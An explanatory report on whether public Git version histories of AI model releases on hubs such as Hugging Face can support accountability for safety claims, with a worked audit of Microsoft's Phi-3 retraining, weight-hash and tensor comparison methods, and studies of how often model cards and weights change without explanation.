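# Can public version histories of AI model releases support accountability for safety claims?

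## What is a version history, and what would accountability require of it?

A version history is a dated record of changes to a set of files. Programmers have kept such records for decades to see what changed, undo mistakes and work on the same code together. Many developers of artificial intelligence now publish their models on websites that keep the same kind of record. The files usually include the model and a document describing the model's uses, test results and limitations. Most of these histories are public, so an outsider such as a journalist, customer or regulator could in principle use one to check whether a developer later changed the model or what it had said about safety.

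### Models, hubs and cards

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that a computer adjusts during training. Together with the model's code and settings, the weights determine how the model behaves. Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints can have the same model name but behave differently, so a test result means little unless readers know which checkpoint was tested.

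A model hub is a website that hosts model files for download and keeps a history of their changes. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models, each in a repository, which is a folder with a record of its past versions. The repositories run on Git, the program that most software projects use for this purpose. Hugging Face also offers "storage buckets" for training checkpoints and other files that need no version control, and these keep no record of a file's earlier versions. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not publish the weights of their strongest models. Customers use these models through an API, a connection over which software sends requests to the company's servers.

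A model card is a document that accompanies a model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a card of one or two pages describing what the model is for, what it is not for, and how well it performs for different groups of people. They wanted the card to give the model's date and version and explain how that version differs from earlier ones, partly so that readers could match known bugs to the right model. Accountability was one of the original purposes, as they also expected people affected by a model to use the card "to pursue remedies".

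On the hub, the card is a text file named README.md, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains. It sits in the same repository as the weights, so one history covers both. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* describes cards as recommended but not required. Existing cards often leave out safety information, and if a card has no safety section, its history contains no safety claims. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the technical categories present more than 90% of the time and the safety-critical ones often less than half the time.

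A system card is a longer safety report on a model or product. The "system" is the model plus the software around it, such as filters and monitoring, so the report can cover protections outside the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, describes the tests the company ran before release, including those its own safety policy requires. Developers use the two names loosely, and the contents vary considerably between companies. Both matter for accountability because they contain statements that someone might later want to check.

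### How a commit works

A commit is one recorded change to a repository. To understand what it can prove, one needs the idea of a hash: a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and that in practice comes out different if even one byte of the file differs. Git's documentation sets out the procedure, which runs in this order:

1. Git hashes the contents of each file.
2. It writes a list of the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list.
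3. It writes the commit, which contains the hash of that list, the hash of the commit before it, the author's name, the time and a short message. Then it hashes the commit.

The last hash serves as the commit's identifier. If H stands for the hash function, the second commit in a repository has the identifier

ID₂ = H(list₂, ID₁, author₂, time₂, message₂)

and the third commit contains ID₂ in the same way.

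The textbook on Git's website gives a small example with real hashes. A file containing the words "version 1" has a hash that begins 83baae. The hash of the list that contains it begins d8329f, and the first commit's hash begins fdf4fc. The second commit includes fdf4fc and has the identifier cac0ca; the third includes cac0ca and has the identifier 1a410e. If somebody changes the words in the first commit, the file's hash changes, and so do the list's and the commit's. The second commit still points to fdf4fc, the commit with the old text. To make the new text part of the history, the person has to produce new second and third commits, with new identifiers. Anybody who wrote down 1a410e beforehand can see that the history has changed.

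Weight files are too big to handle comfortably this way, so the repository holds a small pointer file with the hash of each one, and the chain works the same way as before.

Git stores the full state of the files at each commit and works out the differences only when a reader asks for them. This helps auditors because comparing a commit with the previous version will show that a warning was deleted, even if the publisher described the change only as "Update README.md".

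Git lets people name commits because hashes are hard to remember. A branch is a name that moves to the newest commit each time one is added. A tag is a name, such as v1.0, that people attach to one commit and usually leave there. Tags can be moved, however, so only the hash reliably identifies the exact contents. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of commits and tags on the hub. In the history of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, separate commits change the model card, a configuration file and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. A Stanford repository uses tags such as 4.2.2 and 4.3.0 for successive releases.

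### Four kinds of safety claim

Here, a safety claim is a checkable public statement about a model's risks, test results, safeguards or limitations. How much a version history helps depends on which of these the claim is about.

Test scores are the easiest claims to check. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic first reported that a group of agents working together scored 86.81% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It later corrected the score to 86.57% because it had found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those problems again, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. BrowseComp measures ability more than danger, but developers rely on ability scores when they judge risk. The entry gives the old score, the new score and the reason for the change, which is what a reader would want from any correction.

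A stated limitation is a warning about what the developer does not know or what the model does badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains one that applies to nearly all safety testing, namely that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Nobody can check such a warning by rerunning a test. It is useful because customers see it when they read the card, so its removal would be worth noticing.

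Other claims describe safeguards. For the same model, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, checkpoint encryption and monitoring. These safeguards concern how OpenAI runs its own computers, so even a complete record of the model's files could not show whether the company had put them in place.

Risk classifications place a model on a scale that the company defines, often in a separate policy that it can also revise. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5, roughly the danger that the model acts against its developers' intentions, as "very low",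 though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. If OpenAI changes its definition of "Critical", the label on GPT-6 Astra will mean something different, but the model's repository will not show the change.

### What accountability requires

Castaño and colleagues write that detailed tracking of commits helps "transparency and accountability in model development". A readable log helps transparency, but accountability requires more. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which concerns the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency gives a forum information to work with, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. For Bovens, the possibility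 of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same three parts (information, discussion, sanction) to AI and finds that they are missing in too many cases.

The *Claimant Model*, a design note from Trillian, a software project for tamper-evident records, describes a similar scheme from security engineering. It has four roles: a claimant makes a claim, a believer acts on it, a verifier can check it, and an arbiter acts on reports of false claims. With a model card, the developer is the claimant and the company that builds on the model is the believer. It is much less clear who the verifier and arbiter are.

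Put together, these accounts suggest five tests for a public version history.

1. It must identify the exact model. A name is too loose for this, while a hash of the weights is precise. For models behind an API there is no file to hash, and *Silent Updates* (2026) asks of each provider whether a customer can pin an exact version "that will not silently change".

2. It must preserve what the developer said, and when. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026 and expanded its section on limitations on September 9. A customer who made a decision on September 4 had read a different text. OpenAI logged that change, but not every developer does so. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found nine files that a developer had replaced with changed text at the same address or under the same version label, so that two readers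 could hold different documents with one name.

3. It must show who made the change. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings that the author controls, which proves very little. Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits with a cryptographic key. By the counts that Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, cite, fewer than 2% of the models on the hub use this.

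4. It must make erasure detectable. Publishers sometimes have good reasons to delete things, such as private data in a file, so a ban on deletion would ask too much. The chain of hashes exposes a history rewrite, in which someone replaces or removes past commits, but only to people who kept an old hash. Git may in time delete the old commits, and a newcomer sees an orderly chain. A transparency log, a public list that reveals any tampering with its entries, is meant to close this gap. Changelogs that people write by hand are weaker still. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends that system cards include one, and its own specimen goes from version 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.3. A reader cannot tell whether a version 1.1 ever existed.

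5. It must reach someone able to impose a consequence. This need not be the person who finds the problem. Bovens points to ombudsmen and audit offices, which expose failures and usually leave enforcement to a parliament, and he counts bad publicity as a consequence along with fines. A researcher who spots a changed card could play the same part, provided that a regulator, a large customer or the press takes it up.

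Git was built to help with the first four, at least in part. The fifth depends on institutions, which better software can't provide.

### Discrepancies and false claims

Suppose a card's score on a safety test falls from one commit to the next while the hash of the weights stays the same. The history then proves that the developer published two figures for one model, but not which figure is right or that anybody lied. If Anthropic had changed its BrowseComp figure without a note, an outsider comparing the two versions could have suspected a typing error, a new test procedure or fraud, but could not have told from the text which it was. To settle the matter, somebody has to rerun the test on the right checkpoint under the same conditions.

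A false claim can also remain in a flawless version history for years. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that models on hubs have version records and model cards, but nothing stops a publisher from lying in them. They make the same point about the public logs of website certificates, which do not guarantee that a certificate is good. The logs let a website's owner discover a bad certificate and take action against whoever issued it.

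People disagree about how far outsiders can take that further step. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results, and that proper verification needs independent auditors with access to confidential material. This argument is about models whose weights are secret. It is weaker for a test score on a downloadable model, which anyone with the hardware and the test questions can try to reproduce. It seems almost impossible to rebut for safeguards on a company's own servers.

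The record alone is enough to refute a narrow class of claims. If a developer states that it has not changed the weights since release, but the hash of the weights file today differs from the hash on the release date, the statement is false, and checking it does not require running the model. The record alone cannot refute a rating of "very low" risk. Trillian's designers require claims to be falsifiable, and a rating is falsifiable only if the developer has also published what result would have led to a higher one.

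## What can an auditor read from a model's repository?

In mid-2024 Microsoft retrained Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, and put the new version in the same repository under the same name. The model is small and old by now, but its hub page, *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct*, still shows 475,938 downloads in a single month. The model is a useful example because one commit changed its weights, model card and several settings. An auditor can take every step below without asking Microsoft for anything.

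### Listing the commits

The auditor first copies the repository with Git, leaving out the large files, and prints the log. Protect AI's *microsoft / Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*, a page from a company that scans model files for malicious code, lists twenty of the repository's commits. For six of them, the whole message is "Update README" or "Update README.md". The retraining appears as "Update model (#77)", where 77 is the number of the pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or refuse. Some trivial fixes have fuller messages, such as "Adds temperature=0.7 to prevent Inference API from going off the chart".

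An auditor should copy dates from the Git log, which has exact times. Protect AI's page shows when the company scanned each version, so it dates the retraining to October 2024, months too late. The hub's own file list, Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*, gives only relative ages, and in March 2025 it put the update at "8 months ago". That fits the history of a sibling model with a longer context, where gargamit (2024), in *Update model*, proposed a change with the same title on July 1, 2024, and another contributor merged it the same day.

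Git can also list the commits that changed a particular file, which helps when commit messages are vague. For example, Hugging Face's *bert-base-uncased* repository holds BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its configuration file has four commits between 2019 and 2021. Three have the message "Update config.json" and the last has "correct weights", although the file contains settings and no weights.

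### Recording the hashes

The hub stores weights outside Git because of their size. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, model files run to gigabytes, and a few to terabytes, and anyone who copies a Git repository normally downloads every past version of every file. A settings file called .gitattributes lists which kinds of file are stored separately, such as those ending in .safetensors. For each of these files, Git keeps a pointer file with three lines: the version of the pointer format, the size of the real file in bytes, and the real file's hash, computed with a standard function called SHA-256.

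An auditor can collect the hash of every version of the weights in the repository's history by downloading a few kilobytes of text.

Phi-3's weights are stored in two files. In the update, the first file's hash changed from one beginning f95c89 to one beginning b74927, and the second's from 5de695 to 3f3117. The file sizes stayed at 4,972,489,328 and 2,669,692,552 bytes, because size depends on the number of weights and the bytes each one takes, and retraining changes the weights' values without adding any weights. The 3.82 billion weights take two bytes each, for a total of 7,642,159,104 bytes, and the remaining 22,776 bytes hold labels.

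For each weight file, the auditor should record the commit identifier, file name, hash, size and date of the check, and keep these notes outside the hub, since publishers can delete files and history. The pointer is only text, so it is also worth downloading the file at least once and computing its hash to confirm that the stored file matches.

Hugging Face recently changed its storage system. It bought a startup called XetHub in August 2024 to replace Git LFS (Large File Storage), according to its *Xet History & Overview*. Git LFS compared whole files, so changing one byte meant storing the entire file again. Xet cuts each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores only the chunks it doesn't already have, according to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*. The file's contents determine the chunk boundaries, so inserting a few bytes near the start shifts the later data but leaves most chunks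 unchanged.

The difference matters little for an audit. A Xet pointer still contains the SHA-256 hash of the whole file, along with a second hash for Xet's own use. The second hash comes from a different function, which is BLAKE3 by default in the IETF's draft specification, *XET* (2025). The two hashes won't match even for the same file, so an auditor should compare SHA-256 hashes only with each other.

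### Comparing the model cards

Microsoft included the previous version's commit identifier, which begins ff07dc01, in the new card. Anyone can use it to fetch the old card and compare the two line by line.

Hugging Face's page for the commit marks nearly every line of every text file as changed, including Microsoft's code of conduct, where no words changed. The code of conduct has nine lines, and it grew from 444 bytes in an earlier file list to 453 afterwards, one byte per line. This happens when somebody saves a file with Windows line endings, which use two invisible characters where other systems use one. An auditor can filter out these differences with `git diff --ignore-space-at-eol`. Without that option, the auditor has to read 263 removed lines and 318 added ones, and could easily miss a deleted warning.

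These are some of the real differences and one passage that stayed the same:

| Passage | Before (ff07dc01) | After ("June 2024 Update") |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 3.3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) | 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Training dates | February to April 2024 | May to June 2024 |
| Reasoning strengths | "especially code, math and logic" | "especially math and logic" |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 68.8 | 70.9 |
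| HumanEval, a programming test | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| TruthfulQA score given for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 85.8 | 67.7 |
| BigBench-Hard, a reasoning test | 71.7, no worked examples | 73.5, three worked examples |
| Warnings about limitations | Full section | Same wording |

The new card includes release notes, which give more detail than "Update model." In them, Microsoft reports using additional training data and compares the old and new versions on seven tests. All seven scores rose. The largest gain was on producing output in JSON format, from 11.5 to 52.3. In the main results table further down, however, the model's score fell on six of the 17 tests that appear in both cards, by at most three points. The new card also drops two of the old tests and adds one.

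The number of worked examples shown to the model also changed on three tests, including BigBench-Hard. More examples often raise a score, so the old and new figures may not be comparable. Yet the competing models' scores on these three tests are the same in both cards, apart from rounding. Microsoft may have only corrected the labels, or it may have put new results for its own model beside old results for the others. According to both cards, all the numbers come from exactly the same procedure.

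The release notes don't mention several smaller changes. On three tests, the scores of two competitors, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, were swapped. GPT-3.5's TruthfulQA score dropped by 18 points. The old figure equals that model's score on a different test, TriviaQA, so it was probably a copying mistake. These look like clerical corrections, and there is no sign of bad faith, but a customer who compared Phi-3 with GPT-3.5 on truthfulness in May 2024 would have used a figure that Microsoft later replaced.

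The passage most relevant to safety is identical in both cards. Under "Responsible AI Considerations", Microsoft warns that the model can, among other things, reinforce stereotypes, fabricate information and produce offensive content. These warnings are general enough to be true of both versions, and neither card gives a score on any test of harmful output. Only new safety tests could establish whether the retrained model produces offensive content more or less often than its predecessor.

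### Settings that change behaviour

A model's answers also depend on files that are small enough to read. The update to Phi-3 changed only a software version number in the main configuration file, but it changed the chat template more significantly.

A chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text that the model reads, with markers to show who is speaking. Phi-3's old template handled messages from the user and the assistant but skipped system messages without raising an error. A system message contains the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything, such as rules about what to refuse. If a company put its safety rules in a system message and used the old template, the model never received them. The new template handles system messages.

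The update also removed a marker that the old version placed at the beginning of every conversation. In the old card, Microsoft asked users to make sure the marker was there because it gave "more reliable results", but the new card omits this request.

A publisher could make either of these changes without touching the weights. The model would answer differently but the hashes of its weight files would stay the same, so the auditor also has to record the hashes of the template, the tokenizer files, the configuration and any code. Phi-3's repository, for example, includes a Python file, modeling_phi3.py, that a user's computer can run when it loads the model. The update changed that file too, but the hub's page doesn't show the differences in it or in one of the tokenizer files because they are too large. The auditor needs the local copy to see them.

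Microsoft changed the weights, the template and the code in one commit, so a user who noticed different answers could not tell from the history which change caused them. They could find out by running the new weights with the old template, and the old weights with the new template.

### The renamed tensors in BERT

Sometimes an auditor has a hash but doesn't know where it came from. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* shows how to trace it with `git log --all -p -S <hash>`, which searches the whole history for commits that added or removed that string.

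In the documentation's example, the hash begins 68d45e and belongs to a file of BERT's weights. The search finds three commits. The first, 18c8778, added the file in a pull request on November 10, 2022, and 0a6aa91 brought it into the main history six days later. The third, 5af3687 of April 28, 2024, replaced it. Its message is "Update LayerNorm tensor names to weight and bias", and the pointer changed like this:

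```
-oid sha256:68d45e...
+oid sha256:0bb7a1...
 size 440449768
```

A tensor is a named block of weights, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers passing between parts of the network. The documentation does not name the repository, but Protect AI's *google-bert / bert-base-uncased* lists a commit with the same title there.

New tensor names produce a new hash because the file stores the names with the weights. According to docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, a safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the weights follow. SHA-256 covers the whole file, so changing one letter of one name changes the hash. The file size can stay the same because the software that writes these files pads the header with spaces to a multiple of eight bytes, which leaves a little room for longer names.

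An auditor cannot tell from the log whether the stored values changed as well. An unchanged size is consistent with a renaming, but Phi-3's files kept their sizes through a complete retraining, and the two pointer diffs look exactly alike. Apart from the hashes, the only evidence is the commit message, which can be incomplete. In *Update weights*, a commit to a very small model, Rocketknight1 describes the change as loading and saving the weights again "to fix naming". But the file shrank by 87%, from 3,531,008 bytes to 453,864, which new names alone cannot explain.

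To settle the BERT case, the auditor downloads both versions, removes the headers and hashes what remains. If the hashes match, and each new name refers to the same position as the old one, the values are the same and the commit did what its message describes. If the hashes differ, the weights may have changed or may only be reordered, and the auditor has to compare the tensors one at a time.

An auditor can treat files with equal hashes as identical, but different hashes don't show how much the model's behaviour differs.

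### Comparing the files tensor by tensor

Before opening any files, the auditor should check their format. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) explains that several older formats, including pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads the file. Safetensors files hold only numbers and labels, which is why Hugging Face introduced the format in 2022.

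*BrainSurgery* (2026), which presents a tool for editing model weights, includes a program of about thirty lines that can make this comparison. It lists the tensor names that appear in only one of the two files. For each name that appears in both, it compares the shape, number type and values, in that order. If someone has renamed the tensors in one file, the program would report the old names as missing from one side and the new names as missing from the other, so the auditor has to pair them by hand and run it again. The paired tensors must correspond. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), which compares Google's Gemma 3 with a medical version of it, requires matching tensors to have the same shape and the same role in the network before it subtracts one from the other.

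If values differ, the next thing to find out is by how much. A common measure is the relative change

r = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

where W_old and W_new are the old and new weights, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W. Suppose a tensor has only two weights, 3 and 4, and training changes the second to 4.5. The difference has size 0.5, the original has size 5, and r is 0.1, or 10%.

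Real changes are often much smaller than that. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of ways to combine trained models, one round of extra training moved the weights by 6.34 against an original size of 1427.2, so r was 0.44%. Yet only 6 to 7% of the weights in the three layers the study lists stayed identical to the last bit, compared with 81% in the part that represents the vocabulary.

Different kinds of change leave different traces:

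| Change | Size of the weight file | Tensor comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Same, or different by a few bytes | Names differ; values match once paired |
| Format conversion | Often similar; usually a new file beside the old one | Names and arrangement may differ; values should match |
| Lower precision | About half, from 32 to 16 bits per weight | Number types differ; new values are the old ones rounded |
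| Retraining | Same | Names, shapes and types match; values differ |

Auditors have some reason to check converted weights even when everyone involved is honest. Hugging Face has a tool that converts weights to safetensors and proposes the result as a pull request, and Casey and colleagues note that anyone can run it on any public repository. They also found developers who reported worse performance after converting. A careful conversion includes a comparison with the original model's outputs. When joaogante posted a version for TensorFlow, another software framework, in *Update TF weights*, the largest difference was about 0.00001. The same post also fixed an earlier fault that had left one set of weights out of the stored TensorFlow version.

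A change of precision is easy to mistake for light retraining. Phi-3 stores its weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and rounding a 32-bit number to that format can change it by up to about 0.4%. Over a whole model this gives an r of perhaps 0.15%, not far below the 0.44% from the extra training in *Altair-Nidhogg*. An auditor can tell the two apart by rounding the old file in the same way and comparing again, because the differences vanish if only rounding has occurred.

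Auditors should also state which measure they used. *TopoTuner* (2026), which proposes a method for retraining only part of a model, measures the share of weights that move by more than 0.000001 and the average percentage change per weight. When it retrained all of Mistral-7B-v0.3 on a set of school mathematics problems, 31% of the weights moved by more than that threshold, and the average change was 26%. This average looks drastic beside an r below 1% because it treats all weights alike, so a weight close to zero that doubles counts as a change of 100%.

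The evidence suggests that an auditor can't dismiss a change just because r is small. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the versions that their developers then trained to follow instructions. This training turns a base model into an assistant, yet the relative change was only 0.6% for Mistral v0.3, compared with 11 to 16% for Llama 3.2.

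## How often do released models and model cards change, and are the changes explained?

The Phi-3 update shows how much an auditor can learn from one repository. To find out how common such changes are, researchers have collected commits from the hub in bulk and sorted them with software. Most models have short histories, and publishers often don't explain their changes.

### Bursts of commits and long silences

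*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) reports that 71% of models in the hub's 2023 data had fewer than five commits. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, but the mean was 52.6 days. Most commits therefore come in quick succession, as a publisher uploads files and fixes small mistakes, and a few come months or years later. These late commits matter more for accountability because people may already be using the model.

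A long commit history doesn't necessarily mean careful maintenance. One repository, CivitAI_model_info, had 97,237 commits, but very high counts mostly come from programs that save the model automatically, sometimes after every training step. Among the 100 most popular models, where people had made the changes themselves, the longest history had 185 commits, followed by the language model BLOOM with 108.

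Castaño and colleagues have since analysed more than 680,000 commits from 100,000 models, or nearly seven per model. They found that popular projects often start from a more mature baseline and have fewer basic early commits in their public history. Their developers presumably did that work elsewhere before uploading. An auditor can still see what changed after release, but these repositories won't contain the earlier checkpoints or drafts of the model card.

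### Weights, settings and documentation

An earlier version of the same study, with data from November 2023, breaks the changes down by file. The hub then had about 380,000 models, less than a fifth of today's number. Castaño and colleagues counted these edits across 2.5 million commits:

| File | Contents | Edits | Edits per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gitattributes | Rules for storing large files | 381,570 | 1.0 |
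| README.md | Model card | 224,789 | 0.6 |
| config.json | Main settings | 184,631 | 0.5 |
| pytorch_model.bin | Weights | 137,669 | 0.4 |
| tokenizer_config.json | Tokenizer settings | 137,196 | 0.4 |
| special_tokens_map.json | Tokenizer markers | 133,676 | 0.4 |
| tokenizer.json | Tokenizer | 98,806 | 0.3 |

New repositories normally start with a .gitattributes file, and the number of edits to it nearly equals the number of models, so the counts seem to include the creation of each file as well as later changes. If so, publishers created or edited a card only about 0.6 times per model on average. Some models have no card, so the average is higher for the rest, but the total is low enough that few cards could have been revised often. Most cards probably stay unchanged after they are first written.

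The four settings and tokenizer files together had about 554,000 edits, more than twice as many as the cards. One commit often changes several of these files, so there were fewer than 554,000 separate commits. The figure for weights is too low because it counts only files named pytorch_model.bin, the most common name, and omits safetensors and other formats.

Castaño and colleagues also wanted to know what kind of change each commit made. They gave a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the commit's title and message, the names of the changed files and the differences in the settings files, and had it choose among 15 types. To check the results they labelled 35 commits by hand, and they revised their instructions until the two sets of labels reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.9. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for luck:

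κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of commits on which the labels agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the labels agree on 95% of commits and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. This is a high score, but 35 commits can hardly test the rare types. Only 425 of the 235,128 commits in this part of the study, for example, had the type for changes to running speed.

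The most common types were "training infrastructure" and "output data", with about 31% of commits each, and "project metadata", with 27%. (A commit can have more than one type.) The researchers took these types from a scheme for machine-learning software, and they fit a model hub awkwardly. None of them means "new weights", so a commit that added a weights file with the message "Safetensor added. Use this." counted as output data. A first commit that only adds .gitattributes counts as project metadata, and such commits may make up much of that category. The 31% figure for training infrastructure is therefore not a reliable measure of how many commits changed how a model was trained.

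Castaño and colleagues did not give Gemini the text of README changes, reasoning that these are mostly documentation and would have made the input much longer. A corrected spelling mistake and a deleted warning therefore both count as "external documentation". This leaves a bigger gap for safety claims, because the study can show that publishers edit model cards but not whether they edit the parts about safety.

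The researchers divided each model's history into four phases by number of commits. The first phase contained 62% of commits to project metadata and 77% of commits that changed how data is prepared for the model. Documentation commits were also concentrated early, while commits to training infrastructure and output data were spread evenly over all four phases.

Documentation's share of commits varies with the time since the previous commit. It was highest, at 40%, after gaps of more than a week, so the first commit after a long gap has a good chance of changing the card. Documentation commits also tend to follow one another, and the change made by any one of them can look trivial, so an auditor should compare the card before and after the whole run of edits.

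### Names and version numbers

A publisher can announce a change through a version number. Many software projects use semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The first goes up when an update may break programs that depend on the old version, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs. Hugging Face has no official equivalent for models. Publishers can attach Git tags to releases, but Castaño and colleagues found release tags on only about 550 of the 380,000 models.

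Most publishers who give a version put it in the model's name. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models as they stood in March 2024. They found 148 different ways of building a name, and only 6.64% of the models had an explicit version. Even when a model has one, a reader has to work out which number is the version. In ms-marco-MiniLM-L-6-v2, for instance, the 6 is the number of layers in the network and the 2 is the version.

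The version numbers are not very informative either. Models with a new major version, such as v2 after v1, differed from their predecessors in 31 ways on average, compared with 10 for minor versions. But when Ajibode and colleagues sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. They concluded that publishers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. A move from 1.1 to 1.2 therefore doesn't reliably mean that the changes are small.

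The researchers found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the model's versioned name nor its documentation. They call this implicit versioning. By their standard, Microsoft's retraining of Phi-3 would probably count as declared, because the new card has release notes, even though the model's name stayed the same.

Castaño and colleagues observe that commits to a model's weights frequently change the README as well, and they take this as a sign that publishers keep the documentation up to date. Their observation is compatible with the previous finding, because a commit can change a model card without mentioning what happened to the weights.

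The 41% figure should be read with care because it is a share of changes to files, and some of these, such as renamed tensors and format conversions, don't affect the model's behaviour. Automatic saves during training can also add many undeclared changes from a single repository, although nobody expects release notes for each training step. If the count treats each file separately, retraining a model whose weights fill two files, like Phi-3, would count as two changes.

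The 41% result shows that an auditor can't rely on names and cards to find out when weights have changed, and has to check the hashes. For the reasons above, it doesn't show that 41% of models have changed secretly, or that users of a typical model face a 41% chance of an unannounced update. Castaño and colleagues found similar evidence when they opened the files of 173 releases from 27 models. From one release to the next, the values of the weights usually changed while the architecture stayed the same.

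### Commit messages

A commit message might explain a change that the model's name and card don't. *An Empirical Framework for Evaluating Semantic Preservation Using Hugging Face* (Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian, 2025) reports that 95.6% of commits in its sample had messages containing the word "update".

It is easy to misread the 95.6%. Jia and colleagues started with 1.74 million repositories in May 2025 and removed those with empty cards or incomplete settings, which left 751,964. They drew a sample of 1,000 from these and searched the commit messages for words that suggest maintenance:

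| Keyword | Share |
|---|---|
| update | 95.6% |
| test | 2% |
| style | 1.3% |
| improve | 0.8% |
| refactor | 0.1% |
| optimize | 0.1% |
| security | 0.1% |

These shares add up to exactly 100%. If they were shares of all commits, every message would contain one of the seven words, and none could say just "Initial commit" or "Upload model". The percentages most likely cover only the messages that matched the list. If so, they show that "update" is far more common than the other six words, but not how many commits have an uninformative message.

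The researchers were looking for changes meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so they also left out words such as "feat", a common abbreviation for a new feature. The word "update" does not reliably indicate such a change. For example, they cite a commit titled "Updated bug in TensorFlow usage code", which presumably fixed the bug.

Still, their main complaint seems right, and commits to models other than Phi-3 also support it. Castaño and colleagues give the example of a commit that added several entries to the configuration of MosaicML's language model mpt-7b. Its title, "Upload folder using huggingface_hub", names the upload software but not the change. Another of their examples, a commit to the language model Falcon-40B, has the title "Move to in-library checkpoint (for real this time)". This suggests that an earlier attempt had failed, but only somebody who already knew the project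 would understand what had moved.

An auditor can use commit messages to decide where to look first, but searching them for "safety" or "limitations" would miss any warning deleted in a commit with a vague title.

### Records on GitHub

Many developers keep a second record on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They typically write and discuss the training code there and distribute the finished model on Hugging Face, so an explanation missing from one site may be on the other.

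*On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models...* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared commits on the two platforms for 325 model families with 904 variants. GitHub commits dealt mostly with model versions, code quality, speed and software dependencies, while Hugging Face commits dealt more with descriptions, data and the settings for running the model.

The researchers sorted the families into eight patterns by which site became active first, how much the periods of activity overlapped and how often commits were made. The most common pattern, "disperse", accounted for 39.4% of families. In these families, activity on the two sites overlapped little and came with long delays, and one site often went quiet while work continued on the other. On average, activity on Hugging Face followed activity on GitHub by 15.82 days.

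One of their examples is an Indonesian version of BERT. Its developer created the Hugging Face repository on June 23, 2020, and made no changes there until September 22. During July and August, contributors on GitHub revised the model card, changed the base model in the code, corrected model names and added a training script. The few Hugging Face updates from September 22 onward were mainly to settings and converted weights. Someone who downloaded the model from Hugging Face in August would have had an older description than the one on GitHub, and some of the information stayed out of date afterwards.

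Ajibode and colleagues measured when commits happened but did not trace individual changes between GitHub and Hugging Face, so the 15.82 days should not be read as the time a correction takes to get from one site to the other. A new training script on GitHub followed two weeks later by a spelling correction on Hugging Face could look like a delayed update. Ajibode and colleagues think the real mismatch is larger than their figures suggest, which is plausible because both sites can be updated at the same time and still have different contents.

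An auditor can't fairly accuse a developer of withholding a warning just because the model's Hugging Face card lacks it, since the developer may have published it on GitHub. But a customer who saw only the Hugging Face page would not have read the warning, so the auditor should save both pages and record the dates.

### How much safety text there is to track

A history of model cards is useful for checking safety claims only if the cards contain such claims. The best recent figures for widely used models come from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had what the paper calls safety-specific fields.

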